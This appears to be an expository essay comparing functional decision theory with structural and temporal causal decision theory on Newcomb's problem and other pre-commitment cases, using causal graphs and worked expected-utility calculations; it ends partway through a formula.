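# Functional decision theory and structural causal decision theory on pre-commitment problems

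## Newcomb's problem, causal graphs and pre-commitment

Functional decision theory (FDT) and structural causal decision theory (structural CDT) are two fairly recent theories of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. They matter mostly where somebody has predicted what the agent will do. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a smaller, visible sum of money. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the box if she expected the agent to take it alone. Under both theories, the agent should take only the closed box.

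Two theories that both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem may still disagree about a similar case. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and takes him to the city because she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. By then he has already been rescued, and paying can only cost him money. The dispute over whether he should pay is about whether an agent should act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act before it learned how things had turned out.

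### Expected utility

An act's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, in which each outcome's weight is its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ Pr(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is the act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) measures how much the agent wants o. The agent should choose the act with the highest total. Dollars stand for utility throughout, so $2,000 is twice as good as $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the paper that set out FDT, uses the same convention.

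Most of the trouble comes from the word "if", which can express two kinds of dependence between an act and an outcome. The act may help cause the outcome, or it may only be a sign of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of the first kind. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he doesn't study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities in his expected utility calculation therefore have to depend on the act. A coin of unknown bias illustrates the second kind. When it lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, although the first toss doesn't affect the second.

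### Two arguments about two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.99 has already predicted the agent's choice, and she put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The agent knows all this and may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

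| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes compares the two rows in each column. Whatever the predictor did, the second row is $1,000 better than the first. An act that does better in every possible state of the world dominates its rival, and choosing a dominated act seems foolish. The student reasoned the same way, but his reasoning failed because his act influenced which state he would end up in. Two-boxers reply that the choice in Newcomb's problem has no such influence, because the million is already either in the box or not.

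The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. Suppose she is right 99 times in 100, whichever way the agent chooses. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability that the box is full is 0.99, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, the probability is only 0.01, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

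Each argument has a theory behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act it would be best news to learn it had taken. It reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ Pr(o | a) × U(o), where Pr(o | a) = Pr(o and a) / Pr(a)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In the notation of causal models its formula is:

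CDT: EU(a) = Σ Pr(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The expression do(a) means supposing that something outside the situation makes the agent perform a. If the choice has no effect on the prediction, the probability of a full box is the same number q under either act. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent doesn't need to know q.

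The full versions of both formulas also condition on what the agent has observed before choosing. In the standard problem, the agent has seen nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box, so this makes no difference. It matters a great deal in the traveller's case, because he can see that he is in the city.

Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrational choices. Some philosophers find this reply hard to maintain if the predictor is infallible, since the only real options then seem to be a million dollars or a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel defended two-boxing even in this case, arguing that the one-boxer is certain to get the million but would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Whether that larger payoff is possible depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine a different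 choice, which causal graphs can represent.

### The problem as a causal graph

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows between them, where an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. Structural equations add detail to the graph by giving the value of a variable in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, where one equation is Flame = Gas level × Igniter. With the igniter pressed (1) and the gas on high (3), the flame is high, and with the igniter untouched (0), there is no flame.

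In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2012) defines a structural causal model as consisting of background variables, whose causes lie outside the model; variables of interest, each with one equation; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Chance enters only through this distribution, because the equations determine everything else once the background values are given.

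An intervention, do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. It can therefore change the effects of X but not its causes. For example, someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it has intervened on the flame. The meat will cook according to the new flame, but the gas level stays where the knob set it.

For Newcomb's problem three nodes are enough: Choice, Prediction and Payoff. Let Choice be 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 if it takes both, and let Prediction be 1 or 0 in the same way. The agent and the predictor have no contact at the time of the choice, so something earlier must explain why they match. Call it Disposition, the settled tendency of the agent that the predictor studied, and make it a background variable. The equations are then:

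- Choice = Disposition
- Prediction = Disposition, except that one time in a hundred it takes the opposite value
- Payoff = $1,000,000 × Prediction + $1,000 × (1 − Choice)

The graph has arrows from Choice and Prediction to Payoff. It also has a two-headed arrow between Choice and Prediction, which conventionally represents a common cause that the graph omits. Suppose the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to be disposed to take one box or two.

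Conditioning on Choice = 1 keeps all three equations and discards every case in which the agent takes both boxes. In the remaining cases, Disposition is 1, so Prediction is 1 in 99 of every 100, and the average payoff is $990,000. Conditioning on Choice = 0 gives an average of $11,000, and both averages match the one-boxer's figures.

Intervening gives different numbers because do(Choice=1) removes the first equation, which linked the agent's choice to its disposition. Disposition is still 1 in half the cases and the box is still full in half the cases, so the average payoff is $500,000. Under do(Choice=0) it is $501,000. An agent that started out almost certain it was a two-boxer would get about $10,000 and $11,000 instead, again a difference of $1,000.

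*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the data needed for conditioning and for intervening. For conditioning, it is enough to observe what similar agents choose when they face the boxes and what they get. For intervening, an experimenter has to assign the choices at random from outside, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. The one-boxers would nearly all be rich in the observational study, but in the randomised one they would be $1,000 poorer on average than the two-boxers.

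The rule "choose the act with the best effects" therefore can't be applied until the causal graph is specified. Suppose we replace the common cause with a single arrow from Choice to Prediction, using the equation Prediction = Choice with the same 1% error rate. Deleting the equation for Choice leaves this arrow in place, so do(Choice=1) has an expected payoff of $990,000. Conditioning and intervening then give the same expected payoffs, and an agent that cares only about effects takes one box.

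Temporal CDT treats causation as physical processes ordered in time, so it rules this graph out, because the prediction came first. Structural CDT uses arrows drawn from the agent's perspective, while FDT adds a node for the agent's decision function and intervenes there. In both theories, the prediction is downstream of what the agent controls. MacDermott and colleagues use an arrow from decision to prediction in one of their diagrams, but label it non-causal. They say the same of the reverse arrow, since tampering with the prediction would not alter the decision. Anyone who wants to call the arrow from decision to prediction causal has to explain what "cause" means, if not a physical influence running forward in time.

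### Pre-commitment

Pre-commitment means binding oneself in advance to an act one would not otherwise choose when the time came. Take a woman who wants to borrow $1,000 from an acquaintance. He is a good judge of people and will lend it only if he is confident that she will repay him. Suppose she cares only about her own money and they will never deal with each other again. Once she has the loan, she would only lose by repaying it. He can see that she will think this way, so he refuses. She would do better to sign a legally enforceable contract before he decides.

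Unlike a man who locks the biscuits away in the evening because he knows his wants will change by midnight, she has the same wants and the same skill at arithmetic from the signing to the repayment. Only her position changes, because the loan has come through and she knows it.

A pre-commitment problem is one in which an agent does better if it was bound beforehand to an act that, once it knows its situation, looks worse by its own decision theory. A situation can therefore be a pre-commitment problem for one agent and not for another. Newcomb's problem is one for an agent that follows temporal CDT. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, such an agent will readily accept a binding promise to take one box if the promise takes effect before the predictor makes the prediction, because the promise causes the million to be there. Once the prediction has been made, the same agent without the promise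 takes both boxes. An agent that follows EDT does not need the promise, since it takes one box anyway. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, though, EDT agents need binding as much as CDT agents do. On Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis, both refuse to pay once they are safe, and the driver, foreseeing this, leaves both in the desert.

A correlation between an act and something good is not enough to create a pre-commitment problem. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Refraining is then a good sign, just as one-boxing is. But a CDT agent would turn down an offer to bind her against smoking, however early it came, because binding herself would not affect the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think this case and Newcomb's problem call for different treatment, despite their similar statistics, because a predictor, unlike a lesion, responds to what the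 agent is bound to do.

Defenders of CDT can accept all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box. On this view, an agent who never cultivated the disposition made a mistake earlier, but two-boxing is now the rational act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. This is a further substantive claim that does not follow from the definition of pre-commitment. The woman with the enforceable contract repays because a court will make her, and that reason does not apply to a woman who never signed anything.

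### From Nozick to structural CDT

Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who had thought of it. He presented it as a conflict between dominance and the maximisation of expected utility, and decision theorists had until then accepted both principles. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested resolving the conflict by replacing the conditional probability of an outcome given an act with the probability of a statement of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". Since the choice does not cause the prediction, "if I took one box, she would have predicted one box" has the same probability as "she predicted one box", and maximising expected utility no longer conflicts with dominance. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978, and distinguished CDT from EDT in doing so.

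Causal graphs came mostly from statistics and computer science, where people used them to learn about causes from data. Pearl dates the do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions, to 1995. Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT in 2017, crediting earlier writers such as David Gauthier and Gary Drescher with similar ideas. The name "structural CDT" comes from a 2022 workshop paper, *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models*, which contrasts temporal CDT with a reading of causation in terms of constraints on the sources of variation in a system. Pearl's definition allows any set of equations, so it doesn't determine which way the arrows in a decision problem should point. The 2022 paper proposes an axiom to determine their direction.

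## How structural causal decision theory draws the graph and chooses

Arvind Raghavan named structural CDT in *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models*, a poster at the NeurIPS *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*. According to the abstract, he constructs a scheme in which an adversary tricks a temporal CDT agent into poor choices in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it has to learn. An agent that orients the arrows in its graph by his proposed axiom avoids the trap and does better than temporal CDT in a series of canonical problems.

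The abstract makes no claim about FDT or pre-commitment, and it only outlines the axiom and the trap. The axiom, the procedure and the bandit example below are reconstructions from that outline, so Raghavan's versions may differ.

### Where variation enters

To suppose that an agent chose differently, temporal CDT keeps the past fixed, changes only the choice, and works out what would happen next. *Causal decision theories*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of imagining the world exactly as it was until Lee Harvey Oswald decided to shoot Kennedy, then changing only that decision. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is part of the fixed past, however the predictor arrived at it.

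Structural CDT instead draws each arrow according to where variation enters the system, and its models need not include times. For example, when a gas is held at constant temperature in a cylinder with a piston, its pressure multiplied by its volume is constant, but we cannot tell from this equation alone which of the two causes the other. If an engineer moves the piston with a screw, she sets the volume and the pressure follows, so the arrow runs from volume to pressure. If she piles weights on a loose piston, she sets the pressure and the volume follows, so the arrow runs from pressure to volume, although the gas obeys the same equation.

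Raghavan says his axiom resolves an ambiguity in the theory of structural causal models, and this is probably the ambiguity he means. One possible reconstruction of the axiom is that, in the graph of a decision problem, variation enters at the agent's act, and any variable that would have been different if the agent's deliberation had come out differently is downstream of the act.

Another criticism in the abstract is that research on causal inference has largely ignored the perspectives of agents. Perspective matters here because people in different positions face different sources of variation. A bystander who watches hundreds of strangers sit down at the two boxes sees choices and predictions vary because the strangers differ, so she is right to draw their dispositions as a common cause of both. The agent at the boxes can't look up its disposition and infer its choice from it, because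 it finds out what it is disposed to do by deliberating. The agent therefore faces a single open question about what the bystander treats as two variables, disposition and choice.

In the bystander's model, Choice and Disposition always have the same value, so we can replace Disposition with Choice in the equation for Prediction. This gives the graph with an arrow from Choice to Prediction. Both models fit every possible record of choices and predictions equally well, and they give different results only under an intervention.

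### The procedure

Structural CDT uses the same formula for expected utility as temporal CDT and differs only in the graph that gives the probabilities.

1. List the variables: the act, whatever the agent cares about, and whatever connects them. Here they are Choice, Prediction and Payoff.
2. Orient the arrows. The predictor studied how the agent reasons, so the prediction would have been different if that reasoning had led elsewhere. The arrow runs from Choice to Prediction, and both have arrows to Payoff.
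3. Intervene on Choice, which leaves the equation for Prediction in place.
4. Compute the expected payoffs, which are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

The second step largely determines what structural CDT recommends, and it need not favour one-boxing. Suppose the predictor tests for a gene instead of studying the agent's reasoning, and fills the opaque box for everyone who has it. Half the population has the gene, and the agent doesn't know whether it does. One box is taken by 60% of people with the gene and 40% of people without it. Among people who take one box, 60% find the million, so conditioning on the act gives an expected $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both. But the agent's deliberation doesn't affect whether it has the gene, so the graph has no arrow from Choice to Gene. The box is full with probability 0.5 under either intervention, and structural CDT recommends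 taking both boxes, for an expected $501,000 against $500,000 for one.

Like other CDT agents, a structural CDT agent conditions on what it has observed, which limits how much changing the graph can achieve. MacDermott and colleagues point out that to act as it would ideally have pre-committed to act, an agent has to both choose a decision rule instead of a single act and stop conditioning on its observations. They describe FDT as combining an alternative notion of causality with updatelessness, which means evaluating decision rules by the beliefs held before an observation. On this reconstruction, structural CDT has an alternative notion of causality but lacks updatelessness.

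### An arrow to an earlier prediction

The arrow from today's choice to yesterday's prediction points to an earlier event because the Choice node stands for how the agent's reasoning comes out, and the habits of reasoning that settle this already existed yesterday. The predictor studied those habits and filled the box accordingly, and today the same habits lead the agent to its choice. Every influence therefore travels forward in time, although the arrow looks like backward causation.

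The interventionist account of causation gives some support to such arrows. On this account, X causes Y, roughly, if an intervention on X would change Y. The philosopher Reuben Stern notes in an abstract that the account makes no reference to whether causes come before their effects. An arrow to an earlier event is therefore not a contradiction in terms.

Whether the graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the choice to the prediction depends on how we imagine the choice being changed. If a bystander grabs the agent's hand at the last moment and pushes it towards both boxes, yesterday's prediction stays the same, so by this test the choice doesn't cause the prediction. Interventionists usually have this sort of intervention in mind, because it overrides all the normal causes of the act. A structural CDT agent instead has to imagine that its own reasoning led it to a different choice.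 A predictor who understood that reasoning would then have made a different prediction.

Causal decision theorists may refuse to call this dependence causal. The label does not affect the calculation or the agent's payoffs, but it determines whether structural CDT is a version of CDT or a rival theory that uses the same formula.

### A trap for temporal CDT

The following bandit, with invented numbers, shows how temporal order might mislead a learner. A machine has two arms, Left and Right. Before each round, its owner predicts which arm the agent will pull, and she is right nine times in ten whichever arm the agent pulls. If she expects Left, she loads the machine with $10, which the agent receives whichever arm it pulls. If she expects Right, she loads nothing. Pulling Right always pays an extra $1. On average, pulling Left brings $9 and pulling Right brings $2.

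Suppose the agent has pulled each arm equally often during a long trial period, and the owner lets it see what she loaded in each round. A temporal CDT agent notes that the loading always came before the pull. It concludes that the load is a confounder, something that affects the payoff and merely happens to go together with the choice of arm. The usual remedy for confounding is to compare the arms within rounds that had the same load, and then to average over the loads:

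Expected pay under do(arm) = Σ Pr(load) × (average pay for that arm with that load)

In loaded rounds, Left paid $10 and Right paid $11. In empty rounds, Left paid nothing and Right paid $1. Half the rounds were loaded, so the adjusted values are $5 for Left and $6 for Right, and the agent pulls Right from then on.

The agent now makes $2 a round when it could have made $9, which costs it $700 over 100 rounds. Further experience won't correct the mistake, because the owner now loads the machine in only one round in ten. At that frequency, the adjusted values fall to $1 for Left and $2 for Right. The agent expects $2 and gets $2, and it still values Right $1 more than Left.

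A structural CDT agent that knows how the owner makes her predictions draws an arrow from the pull to the load. Adjusting for the load would then be a mistake, just as it would be a mistake in a trial of a blood pressure drug to compare only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure, since the drug helps by lowering it. The structural agent therefore compares the unadjusted averages, $9 and $2, and pulls Left. Both agents have the same records and can do the same calculations, but they disagree about whether the load is a confounder or an effect of the pull.

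A defender of temporal CDT can reply that the agent got a dollar more in every round than the other arm would have paid, and that the owner offered it worse rounds. The trap counts more strongly against temporal CDT if the agent pays with its own money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021), describes such a case, the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

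A temporal CDT buyer reasons that the contents of the boxes no longer depend on what it does. Let p₁ be the probability that the seller predicted it would take the first box, and p₂ the probability that the seller predicted it would take the second. These can't add up to more than 1, so at least one is 0.5 or less. The corresponding box contains $3 with probability at least 0.5, so the buyer values it at $1.50 or more and pays $1 for it. But the seller predicts three purchases in four correctly, and leaves the chosen box empty in those cases. The chosen box therefore contains $0.75 on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents per purchase.

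As the buyer leans towards one box, it begins to suspect that this box is empty, and the other starts to look better. But at least one box always looks worth more than its price, so further thought doesn't stop the buyer from buying. A structural CDT buyer draws an arrow from its purchase to the prediction and values any purchase at −$0.25, so it doesn't buy.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* points out that anyone who can profit from agents who follow causal decision theory has a reason to make them the Adversarial Offer. The example therefore weakens some philosophers' argument that Newcomb's problem can be dismissed because nobody is likely to face it. It does assume that the seller can predict which of two similar boxes a buyer will choose, and that the buyer knows this.

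### Can the agent draw whichever arrow it likes?

If perspective determines the arrows, an agent might seem free to draw whatever graph it likes. A student could draw an arrow from his lucky socks to his marks. An agent could also draw an arrow from its act to everything correlated with that act. Intervening would then always give the same answer as conditioning, and structural CDT would be no different from EDT.

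The reconstructed axiom rules out both, because an agent that draws an arrow is committed to a claim about what would happen if its deliberation came out differently. Experiments can test such claims. An experimenter might pick people at random and give them a good argument for taking one box, a week before the predictor studies them. If the predictor is accurate, the people who are convinced will get the million. In the version with the gene, the same argument would change some people's choices but not their genes, so the number of full boxes would stay the same. The smoking lesion is like the gene in this respect.

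A temporal CDT agent prefers the randomised experiment that favours two-boxing, where the experimenter assigns the choices after the prediction. Both sides can accept the results of both experiments and still disagree about which one resembles the agent's own situation. One reason to pick the early argument is that the agent reaches its choice by the reasoning that the predictor studied, and nobody assigns it a choice from outside. But the early argument changes what sort of person somebody is, while an agent already sitting in front of the boxes seems able to change only which boxes it picks up, which favours the late assignment. Adopting the axiom means favouring the early argument, but the axiom doesn't supply an independent reason for doing so. Someone who thinks that an agent controls only what comes after its choice will reject the axiom for that reason.

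The word "Calvinist" in the paper's title presumably refers to predestination, over which theologians have had a similar dispute. Suppose that everyone God has chosen to save lives virtuously, and nobody else does. Calvin held that God chose without regard to how people would behave, and that his grace then makes the chosen virtuous. Followers of Arminius held that God chose those whose faith he foresaw. The correlation between virtue and salvation could be the same on both views. But only the Arminian view implies that God would have chosen differently if the believer had responded differently, so a structural CDT agent would draw an arrow from its own response to God's earlier choice only on that view. Which graph is correct depends on how God chose, whichever one the believer would prefer.

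An agent may also be unsure which graph is right. Let w be its probability that the prediction depends on its deliberation, as in the standard problem, and let 1 − w be its probability that the two are connected only through something like the gene, which its deliberation cannot affect. One-boxing is better by $979,000 in the first case, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 in the other. The expected advantage of one-boxing is:

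w × $979,000 − (1 − w) × $1,000

This is positive whenever w is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%, so an agent that gives the arrow even a small chance of being right should take one box. The calculation works for uncertainty about how the predictor made her prediction, but it is much less convincing as a way to settle the philosophical dispute, because a temporal CDT agent can know exactly how she made it and still deny that the dependence should count.

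### Other theories that use causal graphs

Wolfgang Spohn derived one-boxing from CDT without drawing any causal arrow to the past. *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) distinguishes ordinary decision models, in which the act has no causes because the agent is about to choose it, from reflexive models, which also represent how the agent's decision situation (its beliefs, desires and intentions) causes the act. In Newcomb's problem, the decision situation is a common cause of the prediction and the act. An agent that evaluates the decision situation as a whole finds that the one that leads to one-boxing also leads to a full box.

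Spohn treats Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle in the same way. A billionaire will pay a man a fortune if at midnight he intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon, whether or not he later drinks it. Spohn argues that drinking can be rational because the agent should evaluate the decision situation that produces both the payment and the act. This goes further than drawing an arrow from a choice to an earlier prediction, because by the afternoon the man can check his bank account, and a theory that conditions on what he finds there gives him no reason to drink.

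Spohn's approach has its own drawback. If the prediction is a week old, the decision situation that caused it must have existed a week ago, before the agent began deliberating. Spohn can reply that the relevant beliefs and desires were already in place. A two-boxer will answer that the agent is then evaluating something it can no longer change. Two-boxers make the same objection to structural CDT.

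Most philosophers who have used interventions in decision theory have kept the common cause in the graph. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued that evidential and causal decision theorists need not disagree about any principle of rationality, but can disagree instead about what happens when a person makes a decision. Both can maximise expected utility given the information that they will perform the act. The causal decision theorist regards the act as an intervention, which cuts it off from its usual causes, and so takes both boxes. Someone who thinks that no intervention occurs when she chooses will take one.

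Christopher Hitchcock returned to their proposal in *Conditioning, Intervening, and Decision* (2016). He defended an interventionist form of CDT, which recommends two-boxing in the standard Newcomb problem, and extended it to cases involving crystal balls and time travellers. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* concentrates on such cases, in which the agent has evidence about the outcome of its choice. It uses causal models to construct new Newcomb problems that challenge existing interventionist theories, and proposes a new way for the interventionist to update on such evidence.

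The order in which an agent updates on evidence and imagines an act matters when the evidence lies downstream of the act. Suppose a patient sees in a reliable crystal ball that she will be healthy next week, but she still has to choose between two pills. If she first updates her beliefs about her constitution and then imagines taking the weaker pill, her model may give her a fair chance of staying ill, which contradicts what she saw. If she imagines taking the pill first and then updates, she is certain to recover with either pill and might as well take the cheaper one. A structural CDT agent can face the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem, because the arrow in its graph puts the prediction downstream of its choice, and it may see the prediction before choosing.

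Tung-Ying Wu's *Structural Decision Theory* (2021) presents a different theory from structural CDT, despite the similar name. Wu uses Judea Pearl's structural expected utility, which weights each outcome's utility by the probability that the outcome would result if the agent performed the act. To find that probability in a structural causal model, we use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background variables, replace the equation for the act, and compute what follows. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that it is disposed to take one box. On the common-cause graph, the box is full with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, whichever act we insert. Taking one box then has an expected value of $892,000, and taking both has an expected value of $893,000. With an arrow from Choice to Prediction, the same method would favour one box. Raghavan's axiom is meant to determine the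 direction of that arrow, which Pearl's method leaves open.

### The error term in the agent's act

Wolfgang Schwarz has criticised interventionist decision theory over the error term in the equation for the agent's act. An error term collects the influences on a variable that the model doesn't list. Modellers usually assume that the error terms of different variables are independent. This is risky for an agent's act, because the unlisted influences may include the quirks of thought that a good predictor detects. An intervention also deletes the whole equation, including its error term. If the agent's deliberation was part of that term, the theory evaluates an act that the deliberation did not produce.

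The problem is no easier for structural CDT. So far, Choice has matched Disposition exactly. Suppose instead that people act on their settled disposition 95% of the time and do the opposite the other 5%, because of a last-minute impulse that the predictor can't detect. The predictor still reads dispositions with 99% accuracy, so she is right about the final choice 94.1% of the time. If deliberation fixes the disposition, a one-boxing disposition is worth $990,050 and a two-boxing disposition $10,950. The first figure includes $50 from the 5% of cases in which the agent takes both boxes. But if deliberation takes place in the last-minute impulse, it doesn't affect the prediction, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

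The predictor's record is the same in both cases, so the agent can't use it to decide which arrow to draw. The agent also needs to know which part of the process leading to its act counts as its own choice, and whether the predictor was able to study that part.

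## How functional decision theory chooses

FDT identifies an agent's choice with the output of the mathematical function that the agent's reasoning computes. An agent facing the two boxes asks what would happen if that function had the output "one box", rather than what would happen if its hand reached for a box. The output would be the same in the agent's own head and wherever else something computes or accurately models the function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) restates the theory and gives the same account of Newcomb's problem as the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, but the 2017 paper is more explicit about what the agent should do with an observation.

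### Two calculators

A function pairs each input with exactly one output. Addition, for example, pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336. A decision function takes an agent's beliefs, aims and observations as input and outputs an act. The agent physically computes this function, as a calculator physically computes addition.

In FDT, two processes are subjunctively dependent when their outputs match because both compute, or accurately model, the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce this relation with the example of two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators may have different designs, and no signal passes between them. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can still be fairly sure that the other will show it too, unless something like a cosmic ray has upset a circuit.

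The relation between the two calculators doesn't require a common physical cause. They probably share one in the history of arithmetic and engineering, but their displays would match just as well if aliens on the other side of the universe had discovered arithmetic independently and built one of them. Correlation alone isn't enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Ordinary causation is a special case of the relation. If the Paris calculator had shown a different answer, a scribe copying from it would have written that answer instead.

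In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's model of the agent are like the two calculators. The model might be a simulation, a page of notes or a picture in the predictor's head, as long as it tracks the agent's reasoning. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who looks only at eye colour. This predictor is like the one who tested for a gene. An FDT agent that knows the predictor's method takes both boxes, because no output of its decision function would have changed its eye colour.

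### The graph and the formula

FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem has a node called Function, which stands for the output of the agent's decision function. It has arrows to Choice and to Prediction, and both of these have arrows to Payoff. Function therefore occupies the place that Disposition had in the common-cause graph. An FDT agent intervenes on Function instead of Choice, so Choice and Prediction both change. Yudkowsky and Soares give this formula:

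FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

- P is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in its model.
- G is the graph, which records how those variables depend on one another.
- x is what the agent has observed.
- a is one of the available acts, and V is the utility of the outcome.
- E(V | do(…)) is the average value of V after the intervention, and "argmax" picks the act that makes this average highest.
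- "FDT(P, G, x)" in quotation marks is the name of the Function node in the agent's model. Without them, it is the act that the calculation produces. (The original uses underlining for this.)

The formula is not circular, even though the agent's model contains a variable for the result of the calculation the agent is still carrying out. The agent can have this variable in its model without knowing its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

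In the standard problem the agent has nothing to observe, so x is empty. If the agent sets Function to "one box", Choice becomes one box and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. If it sets Function to "two boxes", Choice becomes two boxes and that probability is 0.01. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, so the output is "one box".

Having worked this out, the agent can be 99% sure that the opaque box is full, but it still takes only that box. An FDT agent doesn't keep that probability fixed when it imagines taking both boxes. For it to take both, the function would have to have the other output, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that. Taking both is therefore still worth $11,000, compared with $990,000 for taking one. If the agent instead kept the probability of a full box at 0.99, taking both would be worth $991,000, which is $1,000 more than taking one.

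Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the temporal CDT agent is the one imagining something strange. In their view, it imagines its act changing while its decision function stays the same, which is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that causal decision theorists imagine this. He says that when they suppose that the agent takes one box, they suppose that its decision function has that output too. They hold the content of the box fixed, and since the predictor is fallible, she may have predicted wrongly. If Schwarz is right, both sides let the function change with the act, and they disagree only about whether the prediction changes with the function.

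### What happens to an observation

In the 2017 formula, the observation x is an input to the function, and the agent does not condition its beliefs on x. A CDT agent updates its probabilities when it sees something new. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an FDT agent instead keeps the same probabilities and intervenes on a different node. Its model has one node for the function's output on the input "full box" and another for the output on "empty box", and the agent sets the node that matches what it sees in the box.

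FDT needs the rule because in its graph, as in structural CDT's, the contents of the box are downstream of what the agent controls, and the agent may already be looking at them. If the agent conditioned on what it saw, no intervention could change the contents.

In one worked example in the 2017 paper, a line of the calculation includes the expression "OBS = full", which might raise doubts about this reading but seems to be a slip. The agent can see that the box is full, so the expression looks like conditioning on that observation. But the sum that follows includes a 1% chance that the predictor made a mistake and left the box empty, and an agent that had conditioned on seeing a full box would give that case no weight.

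*Cheating Death in Damascus* lists the agent's observations among the inputs to the function, but leaves them out of the notation:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do("FDT(P, G)" = a)) × u(o[a, s])

Here s is a state of the world, o[a, s] is the outcome of act a in that state, and u is its utility. The paper gives no general rule about conditioning, but one example shows how it treats an observation. An agent has heard a rumour of termites that would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. If there are no termites and the agent would pay on receiving a letter, or there are termites and the agent wouldn't pay, she sends a letter asking for $1,000. Otherwise she sends nothing. Although the agent has received the letter, the calculation also includes cases where no letter came, and it uses the probability of termites from before the letter arrived. The later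 paper therefore treats observations as the earlier one does.

The two formulas differ slightly in this example, but the agent should refuse to pay under either. The 2020 formula combines act a with every state, so it subtracts $1,000 for paying even in states where no letter came. In the 2017 formula, the graph determines what the agent does in each case, so an agent who gets no letter pays nothing. If the predictor is perfect and the probability of termites is 0.5, paying is $1,000 worse than refusing under the 2020 formula and $500 worse under the 2017 formula.

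Yudkowsky and Soares say in two notes that they would rather have the agent choose a policy, which gives an act for every possible observation, than an output for only the observation it has made. They leave this out of the formula because, as far as they can tell, it matters only in some problems with several agents. For example, suppose two copies of an agent sit in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and each can see its own number. Each pulls a left or a right lever, and both win $100 if they pull different ones. An agent that chooses only the output for "room 1" has to guess the output for "room 2". If it thinks left and right are equally likely there, it expects $50 from either lever. An agent that chooses a policy can pick "left in room 1, right in room 2" and be certain of the $100.

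The 2020 paper doesn't mention choosing policies. It says in a note that its authors' favoured version of FDT differs from CDT in a few more important ways, but it doesn't describe them.

### Choosing a decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues define FDT on what they call a mechanised causal graph. Each ordinary variable in such a graph has a second node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. The agent chooses the rule with the highest value of:

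E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

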